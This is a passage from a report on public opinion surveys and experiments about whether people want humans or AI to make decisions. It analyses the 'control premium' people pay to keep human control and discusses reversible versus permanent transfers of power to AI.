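| Human decides with advice from AI | 42 | 41 |
| Human decides without AI | 18 | 26 |
| Don't know | 2 | 1 |

The share of people who wanted a human involved rose only slightly, from 90% in 2022 to 92% in 2023. The share who wanted to keep AI out altogether grew more. By 2023, about 40% wanted only humans involved in the decisions with the highest stakes, such as releasing prisoners or ending a therapy.

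The rise is probably due partly to what people had heard or experienced since 2022, because a principled objection to machines making decisions would have applied just as much then. By the second survey, 96% knew of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Some may have seen it make mistakes, which would be an instrumental reason to want more control. Others may have thought seriously about AI making decisions for the first time and disliked the idea. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out the effects of other events in the 17 months between surveys.

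Baumann and colleagues also told respondents to think of AI systems then in use and their obvious further developments, and to disregard fictional machines that surpass human intelligence. People who chose a human without AI were therefore not rejecting a system they knew to be better. Their answers are more than three years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

### Differences between countries

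The largest international comparison, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), measured trust in AI. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In advanced economies, 39% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. Acceptance of AI was 65% in advanced economies and 84% in emerging economies. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and education.

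*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), a summary of the same study, lists China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the emerging economies where people were most consistently positive about AI. It suggests that people there may have more to gain from AI. If so, openness to AI depends partly on the results people expect, much as it did among upper-income Americans in Pew's healthcare survey.

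Trust in AI didn't remove the wish to control it, however. Overall, 70% of respondents said AI needs regulation, including majorities in almost every country, and clear majorities in every country supported international laws. That support extended to countries where trust was high, which suggests that distrust may not be the only reason people want control. But people in emerging economies were also more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate, so some may trust AI because they think it is already under control.

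Both studies cover Switzerland. Gillespie and colleagues list it among the advanced economies with comparatively high trust in and acceptance of AI, yet in the 2023 Swiss survey, 92% wanted a human to make the decisions or at least check them. People can evidently be willing to rely on an AI's output without wanting it to decide alone. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a similar pattern in surveys from Britain and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

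Countries may differ more over which humans should be in control. In the sixth round of the Global Dialogues, Asian participants had relatively high trust in AI companies and less confidence in government, while Europeans leaned toward public institutions and regulation. Participants from Africa and the Middle East had moderate trust in AI and strongly wanted human oversight. These regional results are tentative, since a region with 8.5% of the world's population has only about 85 participants in a round.

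## Questions and experiments that set human control against better results

Most participants in the Global Dialogues refused to let AI set criminal sentences, even when they had to assume that it decides more accurately than humans. Whether their refusal proves that people value human control for its own sake depends on what they privately believed about the AI, and a little algebra helps to explain why.

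### What a choice can reveal

Suppose a person expects result *a* from the AI and result *h* from a human, and places value *v* on having a human decide, all measured in the same units. The person keeps the human if *h* + *v* is greater than *a*. Choosing the human therefore shows only that *v* is greater than *a* − *h*, where *a* and *h* are the results the person expects, which may differ from those the pollster described.

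Suppose a pollster tells people that an AI reads 95 scans in 100 correctly and a doctor reads 90. Someone who believes both numbers and still chooses the doctor gives up five correct readings per hundred, so their control premium is at least five. Someone else suspects that the company exaggerated the 95 and that the AI really manages 85. This person gives the same answer but would choose the doctor even if *v* were zero, so the pollster can't infer from it how much they value a human decision.

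A positive *v* isn't always about control, either. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) examine why people prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. The causes they list include a desire for agency, a moral or emotional dislike of being judged by an algorithm, and a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm doesn't. The first two belong in *v*, but only the desire for agency is about control. The belief about experts belongs in *h*.

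Economists have measured a control premium in choices that don't involve AI. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With $20 at stake, someone who gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 60% gives up $2 in expected earnings by betting on herself. Based on participants' own estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. Participants did so in 64.9%, and the average participant sacrificed 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

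Participants varied widely around that average. In a working-paper version of the study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that the most common premium was zero, though more than a quarter of participants had a positive premium and some preferred to give control away. The premium also can't be assumed to apply to AI, because the quiz-takers, mostly university students, kept control for themselves, whereas a patient who insists that a doctor rather than an AI read a scan is still relying on someone else.

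### Why most people want both the AI and the doctor

When Quinnipiac University asked about an AI proven to read medical scans better than a human, 81% of respondents wanted both the AI and a human, and only 3% wanted the AI alone. People who care only about accuracy have good reason to choose both. Suppose an AI reads 95 scans in 100 correctly, a doctor reads 90, and each scan either shows a tumor or doesn't. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same scan only once in 200, and they will disagree about 14 scans in 100. The pair gets 99.5 scans in 100 right if a closer look always settles those disagreements correctly, but only 90, the same as the doctor alone, if the doctor's reading always wins. Quinnipiac didn't specify who would settle a disagreement, so respondents could assume it would be settled correctly.

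The question was also about whose *information* people would rely on. A patient could use only the AI's reading and still choose the treatment with a doctor, so even the 3% didn't necessarily favor letting the AI decide.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, which ran the poll, said the result "reflects the lack of trust in AI that we see throughout the poll." If that's right, many respondents didn't fully accept that the AI was better, and their answers are weak evidence about *v*. But distrust probably isn't the only explanation, because 43% of the sample expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, and at least 38% of the sample must have held that view and still wanted a human involved. It seems more natural to suppose that they wanted a second reader. None of the published questions covered whether respondents believed the AI was better.

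### Judges, banks and algorithms

Two earlier experiments varied how well humans and algorithms perform. For *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) recruited about 9,000 Americans from an opt-in sample. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers for either pretrial release or bank loans. In the bail version, each profile gave the crime rate among defendants released by mistake and the shares of white and minority defendants wrongly held in jail. About a third of respondents saw pairs of one human and one algorithm, with performance figures drawn at random from the same ranges.

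Respondents chose a human judge over an algorithm 7.6 percentage points more often, and a human bank manager 4.3 points more often. But a majority chose the algorithm once the crime rate under it was eight points lower than under an otherwise identical human judge.

Taken at face value, eight points of crime is a lot to accept in exchange for human control. However, Bansak and Paulson also asked which kind of decision-maker performs better in the real world. About 40% of respondents thought human judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the human 63% of the time. The 33% who thought algorithms were better on both counts chose the algorithm 56% of the time. If people had accepted the figures they were shown, their beliefs about real courts shouldn't have affected their choices. Many seem to have discounted those figures, so part of the eight points probably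 reflects disbelief in them rather than a preference for human control.

Being attached to human judges could also lead people to believe that human judges do better. People who thought humans do better favored humans more strongly than people who thought algorithms do better favored algorithms, so people may have a small preference for humans that beliefs about performance don't explain.

*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) surveyed people about more everyday decisions, before ChatGPT was released. Its 3,971 respondents came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read about a decision involving a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a traffic fine or a place in a clinical trial. The survey assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the cost, speed and error rate of each, and let the respondent keep the assigned decision-maker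 or switch to the other.

Overall, 52.2% ended up with the algorithm. When nobody knew either error rate, and cost and speed were equal, 65% chose the human. Learning that the two were equally accurate barely changed this: 60% chose the human when both error rates were low, and 64% when both were high. Either a small *v* or some doubt about the stated rates would explain that. But with both error rates unknown, making the algorithm faster or cheaper was enough to reverse the preference, and 65% chose the algorithm.

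Respondents also cared about accuracy, and at least 74% chose the more accurate decision-maker when one had a high error rate and the other a low one. But some accepted more errors to get a better financial deal. When the human had a low error rate, 17% chose an error-prone algorithm at equal cost, and 34% chose it when it was the better deal. People who would choose the less accurate algorithm are unlikely to place a high value on having a human decide.

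The initial assignment also had a strong effect. Of those who started with an algorithm, 62% stayed with it, and 58% of those who started with a human stayed with the human. A preference that depends this much on the starting assignment can't be very firm. The payoffs were also imaginary, and people who work through an online platform may be unusually comfortable with algorithms.

### Giving up one's own final say

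In both of those experiments, as in the Rutgers survey, choosing the human gave respondents no personal control. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) separated choosing a human from having personal control by varying whether participants had the final say. The abstract lists 841 participants across the three experiments, but the samples described in the paper total 631. All were adults recruited through Prolific's opt-in panel.

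In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market with the help of either a human expert or an algorithm. Each helper either gave advice that the participant could reject or made the decision and moved the money automatically. Each also promised a return of 3% or 21%. The researchers randomly varied each helper's role and return, so some participants had to choose between a helper that left them in control and one that promised a higher return. Participants then marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

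The second experiment gave 210 people £1 of real money to invest. The third asked another 210 to imagine a dating service that picked their match with either 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each feature explained. Each range covers the effect of changing the human's offer and the effect of changing the algorithm's.

| Decision | Better results | Participant has the final say |
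|---|---|---|
| Imagined stock investment | 20–26% | 1–2% |
| Investing £1 of real money | 21–25% | Less than 1% |
| Imagined dating match | 8–10% | 13–15% |

In the imagined investment, raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average preference 2.4 points toward it. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm moved the preference by half a point. With real money, the final say made no statistically significant difference. That result warrants some caution because the two returns on £1 differed by only 18 pence. The researchers also chose sample sizes to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small one.

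For dating, by contrast, these participants on average valued the final say over the algorithm's pick more than a 20-point gain in accuracy. Having the final say raised their preferences by 1.7 points, while the accuracy gain raised them by 1.3.

People may have valued control more in dating for its own sake, because choosing a partner is personal and they want to do it themselves even if they do it badly. But the final say is also useful in dating, since a person who can turn down a bad match may end up with better dates from a 75% accurate service than from a 95% accurate one that allows no refusal. Most people know something about their own taste that a matchmaker doesn't, whereas an amateur investor has little reason to expect to beat a 21% return. The experiment fixed the accuracy of the match but not how well the date would go, so it can't rule out either explanation.

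The dating experiment does show that wanting control is different from wanting a human. When the algorithm left participants the final say and the human expert didn't, they clearly preferred the algorithm, averaging 5.55 on the seven-point scale. When the human offered the final say and the algorithm didn't, the average fell to 2.22, in favor of the human. When both offered the same amount of control, people leaned slightly toward the human. In the Global Dialogues, people similarly wanted mostly to decide for themselves and cared less about who else might decide.

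Other experiments found that people like to keep control while they use an AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiations, users preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, even though taking advice required more mental effort. The researchers call this a control premium. Participants who preferred the adviser said it was because they still had control.

In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people prepared dishes in a game with AI partners and earned a bonus for each dish delivered. Most preferred a partner whose behavior they could set, and this preference held after the researchers adjusted for the scores achieved with each partner. This makes it less likely that players wanted control only to score higher. But they also judged the controllable partner more effective, so they may have believed that control helped.

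People can also want to stay involved without caring who has authority. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes an "experiential value of human involvement," which people get from taking part in an activity, apart from its outcome. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday may refuse a better itinerary from an AI for the same reason they would refuse one from a travel agent.

### Better public services and less sense of control

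Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when the state uses AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. They recruited 1,201 British participants through Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read one scenario about each area. Some scenarios described officials doing the work, others described an AI that did it faster and at lower cost, and a third group listed the same benefits but added a problem.

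The scenarios with only benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but they also increased the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points. People evidently felt a loss of control even when they saw an improvement, so the feeling didn't just reflect an expectation of bad results.

However, the experiment measured whether people felt a loss of control, not how much they would give up to avoid it, since nobody had to choose between faster refunds and more control. The choice of questions also made the pattern somewhat more likely. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions," and participants had just read about a quicker tax office. The control questions were whether "we are losing control" over important government decisions and whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect people's lives. These concern citizens'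 control over the state, which many people may have thought was weak before AI was involved.

One of the added problems was dependency. In the tax scenario, the government had laid off so many human auditors that it could hardly go back to the old system. Participants' feeling of lost control averaged 5.43 in the dependency scenarios and 4.14 when officials did the work. The share of participants above the midpoint of the scale rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. Trust in government fell below its level in the scenarios without AI, even though AI brought the same faster service.

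This comes closer than the other experiments to testing how people react when they can't take a decision back from AI. But in the tax scenario, the AI had also made systematic errors and nobody left at the office could find the cause, so participants read about worse results as well as a loss of control. Two other versions, in which citizens couldn't effectively challenge the AI's decisions or nobody could tell how it reached them, produced almost identical averages of 5.36 and 5.43. Irreversibility apparently didn't trouble people more than the other problems did.

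### Why the experiments look more favorable to AI

Large majorities in most polls want humans in charge, but many people in the experiments choose the algorithm as soon as it offers something better. This is partly because the experiments describe a particular task. "AI making important decisions" can bring to mind anything from a spam filter to armed robots, while an algorithm that reviews a disputed traffic ticket is easier to picture and less alarming.

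The experiments also give people information about how well the AI performs. Without it, people have to guess, and many underestimate the AI. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. Strong majorities preferred a human. A brief account of the data behind the algorithm reduced the majority by 11 percentage points but didn't reverse it.

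Comparing AI with humans can also make AI look better, because it draws attention to human failings. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes research in which AI seemed less problematic after people considered the weaknesses of human decision-makers. This can happen even if the AI is biased, so a favorable comparison isn't necessarily well informed. Wuttke and colleagues' scenarios include a similar contrast, describing human tax officials as slow, bored and prone to careless mistakes.

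Finally, little is at stake in most of the experiments. Participants risk losing a few pence on an investment or an evening on a bad date. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, about 44% of people chose a human for the gift card and 56% for the traffic fine. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the two researchers' summary of the study, says that human decisions serve important values such as due process in criminal trials. But in a pilot of their survey, people were no more likely to want a human to decide criminal guilt than to decide a case in traffic court.

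### Single decisions and permanent transfers of power

None of these experiments asked anyone to hand power to an AI permanently. Someone who lets an algorithm decide a traffic case can still ask for a human judge next time. People might care very little about making each decision themselves but a great deal about being able to take decisions back. If so, we can infer almost nothing from a small control premium for loans and fines about the majorities who want an off-switch for the most powerful AI.

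This is a serious objection, but it also makes the permanent case harder to interpret. If nobody can ever replace an AI that runs the tax system, its mistakes may last forever, rather than only until people notice and replace it. Even a person who places no value on human control would therefore demand much stronger evidence before agreeing to a permanent transfer. Making the transfer permanent lowers *a*, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a high *v*. Small, reversible choices are less dramatic, but they make it easier to tell what people are giving up.

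A large transfer of control may also happen through small choices. In the tax scenario, the office saved money, laid off its auditors and then couldn't go back, although no one had voted to make the state dependent on AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success." Schaap and colleagues likewise expect people's readiness to trade control for benefits to help such technology spread. If they are right, people could give up a good deal of control through a series of decisions that each looked worthwhile, even if they would have rejected the whole transfer at the start.

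An experiment could test the permanent case more directly by asking people to choose between two AI systems that govern equally well, only one of which would let people take power back. If participants believed that both would always govern well, preferring the reversible system would suggest that they valued control for its own sake. But that would be hard to believe, because nobody can check in advance that an AI will govern well forever in the way that doctors can check an AI's reading of a scan against a biopsy.
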